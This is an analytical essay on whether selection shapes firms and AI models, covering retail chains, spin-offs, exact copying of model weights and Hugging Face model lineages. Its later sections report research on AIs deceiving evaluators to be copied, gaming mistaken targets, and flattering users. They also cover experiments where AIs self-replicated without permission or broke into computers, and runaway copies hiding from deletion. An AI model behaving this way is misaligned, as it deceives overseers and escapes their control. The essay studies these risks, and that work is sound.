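These arguments are stronger against firms evolving complex adaptations than against selection in general. A reader replied to Yudkowsky that a single step of selection can have dramatic results if it favours a rare type that already exists. For example, selection can make discount stores more common even if it didn't produce the first one.

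### Growing instead of reproducing

A successful firm also doesn't need offspring, because it can grow by hiring more people, building more plants and taking customers from its rivals. Price thought that selection applied to collections of inanimate objects as well as to living things, according to *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018). If a firm's share of an industry's output grows from 10 to 12 per cent, we can treat the firm as its own successor and set w at 1.2. Δz is then the change in the firm's score.

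This answers the objection that corporations don't have children, but a growing firm still has to keep its advantage. A plant typically keeps 60 to 80 per cent of its productivity advantage from one year to the next, according to studies that Syverson cites. A plant that kept 70 per cent each year would have 24 per cent of its original advantage left after four years. The real decline is probably slower, because errors in the data exaggerate how much plants change. Some differences between plants may also be permanent, even if others disappear after a good year.

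There is better evidence of continuity in how firms treat their staff and make decisions. In *Set in Stone*, Li, Liu and colleagues found that firms with strong or weak cultures tended to still have them a decade later. Most of the variation in culture came from lasting differences between firms, which seem to date from around their founding. This is evidence against Branwen's claim that companies can't hold on to their cultures. It also suggests that a badly run firm may not improve much by itself, so it matters more whether better firms can replace it.

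### How chains took over American retail

American retail is a good place to look for such replacement, because chains open new stores by copying old ones. In *Productivity Dispersion and Structural Change in Retail Trade*, Smith, Blackwood and colleagues (2024) found from census data that national chains (defined as those in at least six states) increased their share of stores from 18 to 31 per cent between 1987 and 2017. The share of independent stores fell from 64 to 56 per cent.

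They divided the growth in labour productivity (sales per hour worked, after adjusting for prices) into several sources. The figures are roughly percentages of growth over each decade:

| Source of growth | 1987–1997 | 1997–2007 | 2007–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving stores became more productive | 5.2 | 17.4 | 6.5 |
| Surviving stores that began with high productivity gained market share | 3.7 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
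| Interaction of these two changes | −5.2 | −7.4 | −5.7 |
| Existing firms opened stores | 8.0 | 12.6 | 3.0 |
| New firms opened stores | 1.9 | 1.4 | −0.9 |
| Stores closed | 5.0 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Total | 18.6 | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Market share shifted toward stores that were already productive, as selection requires. But stores that gained share tended to become less productive, or stores that lost share tended to become more productive, and this negative interaction cancelled the benefit of the shift in every decade. Growing stores may have failed to keep their advantage, or shrinking ones may have cut staff faster than they lost sales.

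Selection worked better through closures and new stores. Closures added a similar amount to productivity growth in all three decades, mostly because whole firms went out of business. Independent stores that closed were 29 to 36 per cent less productive than those that survived. In the first two decades, new stores opened by existing firms contributed far more than new firms did. We would expect this if successful retailers were replicating themselves, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that corporations can't replicate at all.

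The method exaggerates the contribution of new stores because it compares them with the industry's average ten years earlier. Even if a new store is only average for its time, the method counts a decade of general progress as part of that store's contribution. Chains' surviving stores were also only 9 to 20 per cent more productive than surviving independents, and almost a fifth of independents were in the most productive fifth of all stores.

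In 2017, differences between stores of the same firm made up only 12 per cent of the variation in productivity. That figure understates how much a chain's stores differ, because it includes independent stores, which have no other stores in their firm to differ from. Chain stores were 44 per cent of all stores. If they varied about as much overall as independents did, roughly 27 per cent of the variation among them was within firms.

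That would still mean that stores share most of what makes their chain more or less productive than others. They may share it without copying each other's routines very accurately, however. A good central warehouse or a well-known brand raises sales at every store, including a badly run one. (Franchise outlets that left the template were more likely to close, though it's unclear how often that was the cause.)

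*National Chains and Trends in Retail Productivity Dispersion* (2025) found that productivity differences among stores in the middle of the range shrank between 1987 and 2017 when stores are weighted by number of employees. The paper suggests this happened because more business moved into chain stores with similar productivity. When all stores count equally, the gap between the bottom and the middle grew. So chains seem to have made the typical retail worker's store more like other stores, while many weak stores stayed open.

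### Customers reward more than productivity

Some of the puzzle has more to do with demand than with copying. In *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences* (2012), Syverson describes his work with Lucia Foster and John Haltiwanger on simple products such as cardboard boxes, white bread and sugar. They could measure how many units each plant made, so they could separate its efficiency from the demand for its products. A change in demand affected a plant's chance of survival four times as much as an equal change in its efficiency.

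New plants were more efficient than established ones but sold far less, because they had not yet built up a customer base. An efficient firm can therefore fail to take over even if it copies its routine perfectly. In the worked case, lacking a customer base is like reducing the stronger firms' number of successors from 1.2 to 1.05.

If this is right, productivity gaps should be smaller where customers can switch suppliers easily. Syverson found this across 443 manufacturing industries: those with more interchangeable products had smaller gaps and higher typical productivity. He found the same pattern within the concrete industry, where producers compete mostly with others nearby because ready-mixed concrete is expensive to transport. In areas with more construction, which supported more producers, the least productive producers and the average producer were both more productive than elsewhere.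 Either competition forced weak firms to close, which would be selection, or it forced them to improve, which would not.

### Do spin-offs take after their parents?

Firms sometimes have something like offspring, when employees leave to found their own company, usually called a spin-off or spinout. Muendler and Rauch (2018), in *Do Employee Spinoffs Learn Markets from their Parents?*, counted a new Brazilian firm as a spin-off if at least a quarter of its workers came from the same existing firm. By that definition, 29 per cent of new domestically owned private firms with five or more employees were spin-offs.

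Spin-offs resemble their parents, but not very closely. *Falling Not Far from the Tree* (2019) found that a start-up's practices overlapped almost 10 per cent more with those of its founders' former employer than with those of other established firms. About 70 per cent of comparisons between start-ups and unrelated firms showed less similarity than the average start-up had with its parent, whereas we would expect closer to half if parentage made no difference. Founders were more likely to bring practices that were clearly defined and had low causal ambiguity, which fits Szulanski's findings on transfers within firms.

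Firms also pass on their culture to start-ups founded by former employees. In *Cultural Spawning*, Ahn and Greve (2025) used employee reviews on Glassdoor to compare American technology start-ups with their founders' previous employers. The start-ups took on parts of the older firms' cultures, especially when the founder had worked there for a long time or when the culture was consistent or unusual. Founders may also have chosen employers whose culture they already liked, in which case not all of the resemblance was inherited.

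The most detailed evidence on what happens to an inherited advantage comes from Muendler and Rauch, who compared 446 exporting spin-offs with other exporters in the same industries and towns as the parents. In their first year, the spin-offs sold to 51 per cent more of their parents' export markets than the other exporters did, even after allowing for similar products. They weren't especially likely to sell to countries the parent had not yet entered, so they had probably learned about particular markets from the parent. After four years the difference was no longer statistically significant, because the other exporters had caught up.

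This looks like fading heritability but has the opposite effect on the industry. The spin-offs' rivals acquired the same advantage, whereas it would have been lost if the spin-offs had forgotten what they learned. The sample is unusual, though, because only 2 per cent of Brazilian spin-offs exported at all.

Evidence on more than one generation is scarcer. In *Imprinting through inheritance*, Ellis, Aharonson and colleagues traced family trees of firms and measured each generation's tendency to found new firms. Conditions in the founding era strongly affected the first generation but had no direct influence on later ones, although each generation influenced the next. For this one trait, the result roughly matches the blurring that Yudkowsky described.

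Having many spin-offs isn't always a sign of success. *Spin-offs* (Cabral and Wang, 2010), a study of early American car makers, argues that employees leave because they learn either that they are good entrepreneurs or that their employer is in trouble. Spin-offs often coincided with the parent's exit from the industry, especially if the parent was unproductive. If failing firms leave as many offspring as successful ones, the covariance between success and number of offspring is zero, and even perfect inheritance wouldn't improve the average firm.

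A firm may do better by expanding than by producing spin-offs. Natarajan Balasubramanian and Mariko Sakakibara compared spin-offs with new sites that the parent firms opened in the same industry, according to the Strategic Management Society's *SMJ study highlights how new establishments of parent firms outperform spinouts*. The parents' sites were bigger and grew faster. Slightly fewer of them survived to age three (59 per cent, compared with 64 per cent of spin-offs), but the difference had almost gone by age seven. The researchers suggest that parents close disappointing sites sooner because they have other uses for the money. Parents can also spend more on a new site, so its faster growth doesn't show that it is a better copy.

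### Imitation and deliberate search

A good practice can spread even if the firm that invented it never grows. One reader objected to Yudkowsky that other corporations were likely to copy a successful idea without anything like biological reproduction. Another replied that few American companies had adopted statistical quality control, despite decades of efforts to promote it. The first reader then weakened "likely" to "conceivably could be".

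The Price equation can include imitation if we follow practices instead of firms and count each new adopter as a successor. Firms then don't have to produce new firms, but the copying still has to be accurate, and outsiders usually copy less accurately than owners do. Few of the Indian weaving firms' new practices spread to other firms. But Brazil's exporters show that rivals can catch up, at least on something as easy to observe as which countries buy a product.

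Managers also look for improvements on purpose, whereas biological mutation is undirected. In the Price equation, their discoveries are part of Δz, which covers every change except selection. If each firm in the worked case found an improvement worth 0.3, the average would rise by 0.3 even if all the firms left the same number of successors. That is a larger rise than one round of selection produced with perfect copying.

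Such improvements can be large and fast. Steven Levitt, John List and Syverson studied a car assembly plant where defects per vehicle fell by more than 80 per cent in eight weeks. When a second shift then started, its defect rate was already lower than the first shift's, although its workers were different. The two shifts also tended to have trouble with the same steps. Evidently, much of what the first shift had learned was now built into the plant's equipment and procedures, along with the remaining faults. The second shift replicated the first very accurately, but it worked in the same building with the same machines.

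Retail also had large improvements of this kind. Between 1997 and 2007, stores that stayed open became much more productive, and those in national chains improved by 26 per cent on average. Some of that may have come from imitating other chains, but Smith and colleagues can't tell how much.

Firms can therefore improve through imitation and deliberate search without inheriting much. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who already credited people with designing most of what is complex in a corporation. The expansion of chains is a better objection to his view and to Branwen's, because successful chains did make more copies of themselves, although people planned the copies and kept changing the original.

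Branwen thinks selection still matters as a check on the results of deliberate planning. Managers learn much faster from sales figures and experiments than from bankruptcies, but they can misread the results. Bankruptcy is slow and wasteful, and it doesn't show which of a firm's decisions was the mistake. But a firm can't survive for long by doing well on the wrong measure, because it still has to pay its bills.

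## What does exact copying of AI models change about selection?

When a company copies a routine to a new site, the copy usually lacks some of what made the original good. Copying an AI model's weights avoids this loss. In terms of the Price equation, the heritability of anything the weights determine is 1, so an advantage can last through any number of copies. But exact copying doesn't produce new advantages, because selection also depends on differences and identical copies have none.

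### Copying a whole team

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Branwen contrasts companies with software such as the board-game program AlphaZero. People can copy such a program any number of times, every copy plays as well as the original, and programmers can keep improving it. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) builds on this contrast by imagining companies whose workers and managers are all AIs that can do basically anything a person can. Such a company could make a million copies of its best engineer, tacit knowledge included. It could also copy a team that had worked well together and give each copy a different project.

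Investors can't make 100 copies of someone who is unusually good at founding hardware companies and give each copy $100 million, but they could do this with an AI founder. Patel therefore expects AI companies to evolve in a way that human companies can't. He presents his essay as casual speculation and is only 25 per cent sure that it roughly describes how such companies would work.

Copying a whole team, rather than one worker, would preserve the members' understanding of each other. If a company copied the crane operator in Nelson and Winter's example along with the colleague who gives the hand signals, the copies would already agree on what the signals mean. This works only if the whole team consists of AIs, since any people at the new site would still have to learn the signals.

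### Two versions of a model

Suppose that a new version of a model makes up 1 per cent of the copies in use and an old version makes up the rest. In each round, companies make 10 per cent more copies of the new version, relative to how many are already running, than of the old one. The ratio of new copies to old ones is then:

ratio after n rounds = (1 / 99) × 1.1ⁿ

The new version passes half of all use in 49 rounds. If companies make twice as many copies of it, it needs only 7. The starting share matters too:

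| New version's starting share | Rounds to pass half, 10% more copies | Rounds to pass half, twice as many copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 4 |
| 1% | 49 | 7 |
| 0.1% | 73 | 10 |

With the 10 per cent advantage, the new version gains about 0.1 percentage points in the first round, but about 2.4 points in a round that starts with the two versions equally common. Its gains then shrink as the old version becomes rare. Once the old version is gone, change stops, however good or bad the remaining version is.

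Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, analyse a similar model, in which part of a population already has the behaviour that suits a new environment. They call the delay when this type is rare the "seed penalty", and it can be arbitrarily long. If nobody starts with the better behaviour, selection alone never produces it.

In the worked case, the new version would never spread, despite its advantage, if one in ten of its copies came out no better than the old version. Each existing copy of the new version would then lead to 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 copies that keep the advantage, while each old copy would lead to 1. With exact copying, even a very small advantage lets a new version spread if the advantage lasts.

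In practice it may not last. Copying a file takes minutes, but customers take much longer to decide which model to use, and companies need chips to run it. If customers reconsidered once a month, 49 rounds would take about four years, and developers would probably have replaced both versions by then. Selection among existing models therefore probably matters most when one is much better than the others, or when a few large companies can switch all their copies at once.

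### Copies that can't evolve

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky also considers microscopic machines that copy themselves. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, had suggested encrypting the machines' instructions so that changing a single bit would scramble all of them. Each machine would pass on an exact copy of the original instructions, so a mistake in building one machine would not affect its descendants. Yudkowsky concludes that such machines would hardly evolve, even though they copied themselves and competed for resources.

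He allows for one exception. A robot arm that fails to attach a carbon atom might build another arm with the same defect, and the defect could spread even though the instructions never changed. But he doubts the defect would much affect how fast the machines reproduce. In his example, a defective machine copies itself every 999.99999 seconds instead of every 1,000. Defective machines would need about 660 million doublings to grow from 1 per cent of the population to half, and the machines would run out of atoms long before that.

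Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, point out that evolution by natural selection needs copying that is accurate but not perfect. They count most computer viruses as only a marginal case because the viruses reproduce without mutating. AI models are similar in this respect, because a checksum lets a company discard a damaged copy before using it. Boudry and Friederich also ask whether variation among AI systems will come from copying errors or from designers. Because computers detect copying errors so well, the variation will almost certainly come from deliberate changes and their side effects.

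### Where new versions come from

A developer can train a new model from scratch. The new model may reuse its predecessor's data and methods, but none of its weights. The developer can also fine-tune an existing model, or merge two or more by combining their weights, which gives the new model more than one parent. Even rounding a model's weights to save memory produces a slightly different model.

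Copies with the same weights can also have different instructions and stored notes in different offices. If one office does better, the company can copy its notes to the other, including anything useful the model recorded there. Biological offspring mostly don't inherit what their parents learned. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research expects AI systems to inherit such acquired traits and also to improve by design, without waiting for random mutations.

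Lo and Zhao compare selection with these faster routes. If learning closes a tenth of the remaining gap to the best behaviour in each generation, half the gap is gone after seven generations, even if nobody had the best behaviour at the start. In a third version of the model, an AI also generates several variants of itself and keeps the best. When the problem is as easy as the model allows, trying one variant per generation typically leaves 37 per cent of the gap, and trying ten leaves 5 per cent. This version assumes that every variant is at least a slight improvement and that an outside evaluator can always pick the best one, and both assumptions favour AI.

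Identical copies can also do different work. In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents to tackle the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Lo and Zhao recount that the agents tried different approaches, shared what they found and built on the most promising results. In about 88 hours they found a proof that a smooth outside force can make the equations break down in finite time, then spent another 17 hours checking it by computer. Many of the agents were presumably copies of the same model, in which case the variation that mattered was in their attempts rather than their weights.

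Deliberate redesign has its own risk, because a descendant may have little in common with its parent. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AIs that each design their successors, while people decide how much computing power each successor gets. Without further assumptions, the AIs need not become more successful at reproducing, because each could design a worse successor.

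Harris then adds a condition he calls locking, under which every AI has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself. If there is also an upper limit on success, the population moves towards the most successful designs it can reach. Exact copying makes locking easy to achieve, since a developer that dislikes a new model can go back to the old file. A company that has reorganised a factory usually can't restore the old routine as easily, because some of the people who remember it will have left.

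### Two million models on Hugging Face

The website Hugging Face hosts models that anyone can download, and many are modified versions of other models on the site. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) built family trees from the recorded relationships among 1.86 million models on the site. One tree starts with a model from IBM and contains 147 models. The original has 18 children, only two of which have children. Some lines of descent on the site run to nearly 40 generations, whereas Yudkowsky thought corporations had gone through ten at most.

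The study treats each model's metadata as its DNA. The metadata is a short description that includes the model's licence, languages and task. Models in the same family were more alike than models picked at random, but two fine-tuned models with the same parent were, on average, more like each other than like the parent.

Sibling models resemble each other more than they resemble their parent. If each child changed at random, siblings would differ more from each other than from the parent. Laufer and colleagues infer that changes are frequent and tend to go in the same direction. For example, the licence changed in 15 per cent of about 320,000 parent–child pairs. The researchers found an order of the 20 most common licences that matched 84 per cent of the changes among them, and it ran roughly from restrictive to permissive. Some developers may have broken the terms of the parent's licence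 by making these changes. Child models also tended to list fewer languages than their parents, and increasingly listed only English.

This is good evidence that people make similar changes to many models, but it is weak evidence of how well a model's abilities survive fine-tuning. A developer can change a licence without changing the weights, or change the weights a great deal without editing the description. Siblings may also look alike because their developers used the same software, which fills in part of the description. About 30 per cent of modified models have documentation that mentions automatic generation.

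The study also doesn't test whether better models have more descendants. A model might have many because it was good, or because it came out early, had a well-known developer or was small enough to run on a home computer. A trait might also become common through *founder effects*, because the few models that started a large family happened to have it. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) examines these effects in the same data, for models that handle both images and text.

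### Who decides what to copy?

Developers decide which models to release, develop further or withdraw. Hosting companies decide which released models to offer, and customers decide which to use. A model's behaviour influences all these decisions, and the people making them may want different things. For example, a customer may prefer a model that flatters her, even if its developer would rather it didn't.

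Some of these decisions depend on how good an AI seems as well as how good it is. In one version of Harris's model, an AI's success is the sum of its real ability and its ability to deceive the people who evaluate it. If one AI scores 10 for ability and 0 for deception, and another scores 9 and 2, people make more copies of the second because its total is 11, even though it is less capable. Over many generations, selection increases both ability and deception. Harris suggests basing these decisions on objective tests of performance instead of human judgment.

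However, an objective test can measure the wrong thing. When Lo and Zhao give their evaluator a mistaken target, measured performance keeps improving while the AI approaches the wrong behaviour, and trying more variants speeds this up. Selection based on real results can correct this, but perhaps only slowly. Branwen similarly argues that bankruptcy is a slow check on companies that pursue the wrong measure.

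### Natural selection or breeding?

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would favour AI systems over humans. In Boudry and Friederich's summary, he holds that AI development meets the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, which are variation, differences in reproduction, and inheritance. Hendrycks expected competition among AI developers to produce selfish, power-seeking AIs, because natural selection usually produces selfish creatures.

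Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the three conditions, but they point out that dog breeding does too, and it has made many dogs meek and obedient. They think the important question is who controls reproduction. Developers choose which AI systems to build and release, so the systems are domesticated. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, because their traits depend on what the breeders want. People also breed fighting dogs, and an army might breed lethal AIs. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs that escaped human control and competed to copy themselves would be very dangerous.

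The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels drew a similar distinction in a 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*. In their "breeder" scenarios, people control reproduction and set the selection criteria, while in "ecosystem" scenarios selection arises without human control. They think AI development is moving towards ecosystem scenarios. They also object that developers select AI systems for intelligence, which might make the systems harder to control, unlike the traits farmers breed animals for, such as fur colour or the taste of milk.

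Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that developers have spent decades making chess programs stronger without making them any harder to control. This is weak evidence about more general systems, because a chess program can only play chess. He is more convincing when he answers the objection that anyone can copy and modify open models. Thousands of people with different goals are still breeders, and a similar process produced the many breeds of dog. Having many breeders might even make all AIs less likely to end up with the same bad trait.

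In July 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can go wrong even under human control, because breeders can judge a complex AI only by how it behaves in tests. Suppose a model fails disastrously once in a million requests. A test of 10,000 requests has a 99 per cent chance of missing the fault, but copies that together answer a billion requests will fail disastrously about 1,000 times. Exact copying strengthens this objection because it reproduces every hidden trait along with the ones the breeder chose.

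Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit request, and others in which they broke into computers to do so. These experiments show that an AI can reproduce without a breeder's permission. They don't show evolution, as Müller and colleagues acknowledge. A runaway model that made only exact copies of itself would barely evolve, for the reason Yudkowsky gave, though it could still do a lot of damage. It could begin to evolve if the copies edited their own instructions or fine-tuned one another.

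If that happened, trying to delete the copies could make the problem worse, because any survivors would tend to be the best at hiding. Boudry accepts this, but expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. Early good behaviour wouldn't show that selection still favoured helpful AIs. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AIs that are no longer under human control, and finds that the mix of types doesn't change immediately. AIs that people had bred to be helpful might therefore remain common for a while even if selection now favoured others.

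Much of the dispute over the term "natural selection" is about wording, since both sides agree that breeding differs from uncontrolled reproduction and that uncontrolled reproduction is dangerous. They disagree about how close it is. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators need measurable thresholds to tell when a system has become too capable of evolving. Without such thresholds, it is hard to say what evidence would change either side's mind.

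### Faults that every copy shares

Every copy of a model has the same faults in its weights, so it is risky to have one copy check another's work. Suppose a model gets 10 per cent of questions wrong. If three checkers each made that many mistakes independently, a majority would be wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. If three copies always fail on the same questions, the majority is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Real copies are probably somewhere in between, because they don't always give the same answer.

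Using models from different developers should help, but perhaps less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often pairs of models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Two related Llama models did so 97 per cent of the time. One Google model and one from the company Writer did so 99.87 per cent of the time, although neither company had publicly said that the models were connected. Agreement was higher when models shared a developer or an architecture. It was also higher among more accurate models, so a company that picks the best model from each of several developers may end up with models that have quite similar faults.

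*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. The models' errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests that the models learned from much of the same text and that their developers trained them in similar ways.

These correlations are weaker evidence of shared faults than they seem. The study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who gave every coin toss a 50 per cent chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors, even though no better forecast was possible. A fairer test would compare the models with equally accurate human forecasters, to see whether the models' errors are more alike than the difficulty of the questions would explain.

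Shared faults are also easier to repair, because a developer can correct a fault once and then replace every copy, whereas a restaurant chain would have to retrain thousands of cooks. But a bad correction would reach every copy at once, as with Intel's simultaneous changes, so a company may want to keep some copies on the old version for a while.

### What a copied team leaves behind

Patel's argument is strongest for work that software can do from start to finish, because everything the team uses is then a file. But most firms also have things they can't copy this way. If AI workers ran one of Intel's factories, a second factory would still need matching machines and water pipes. Syverson also found that demand affects a plant's survival more than efficiency does, so copying an efficient team may not be enough for a firm to take over its industry.

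Patel expects that if workers are easy to copy, a firm's advantage will lie in its intellectual property and its knowledge of its industry. General Motors might obtain the equivalent of Tesla's engineers, but it still couldn't legally get Tesla's self-driving model or the millions of hours of driving data behind it. The model and the data are also files, so Tesla has to rely on secrecy and the law to protect them. A firm could therefore copy such files exactly to its own new sites while keeping them from its rivals, the combination that would help it most.

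AI workers that can be copied exactly might give a firm no advantage over its rivals. If a developer sells the same model to every firm in an industry, they all improve but none gains on the others. Selection among firms would then depend on what still differed, such as their data, their customers and how well they used the model. For one firm to pull ahead as Patel describes, it seems to need a better model than its rivals can buy.

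A team's success can come from luck as well as skill, and even an exact copy doesn't inherit the luck. But the part of an AI team's advantage that came from skill would pass in full to copies of its copies, whereas each round of copying a human team would probably lose some of that team's skill.

Patel asks why there would be any other firms if one firm could copy whatever it needed. He doesn't think a single giant firm is inevitable, because a firm that grows too large may lose touch with what customers want, and competition is a check on that. He suggests that a large firm could run its own form of evolution by giving more money and computing power to departments that do well. But if 100 departments had the same weights, instructions and data, and faced similar markets, the best of them would only have been lucky, and the firm would gain nothing by copying it. The firm would have to make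 the departments different on purpose to learn anything from their results.
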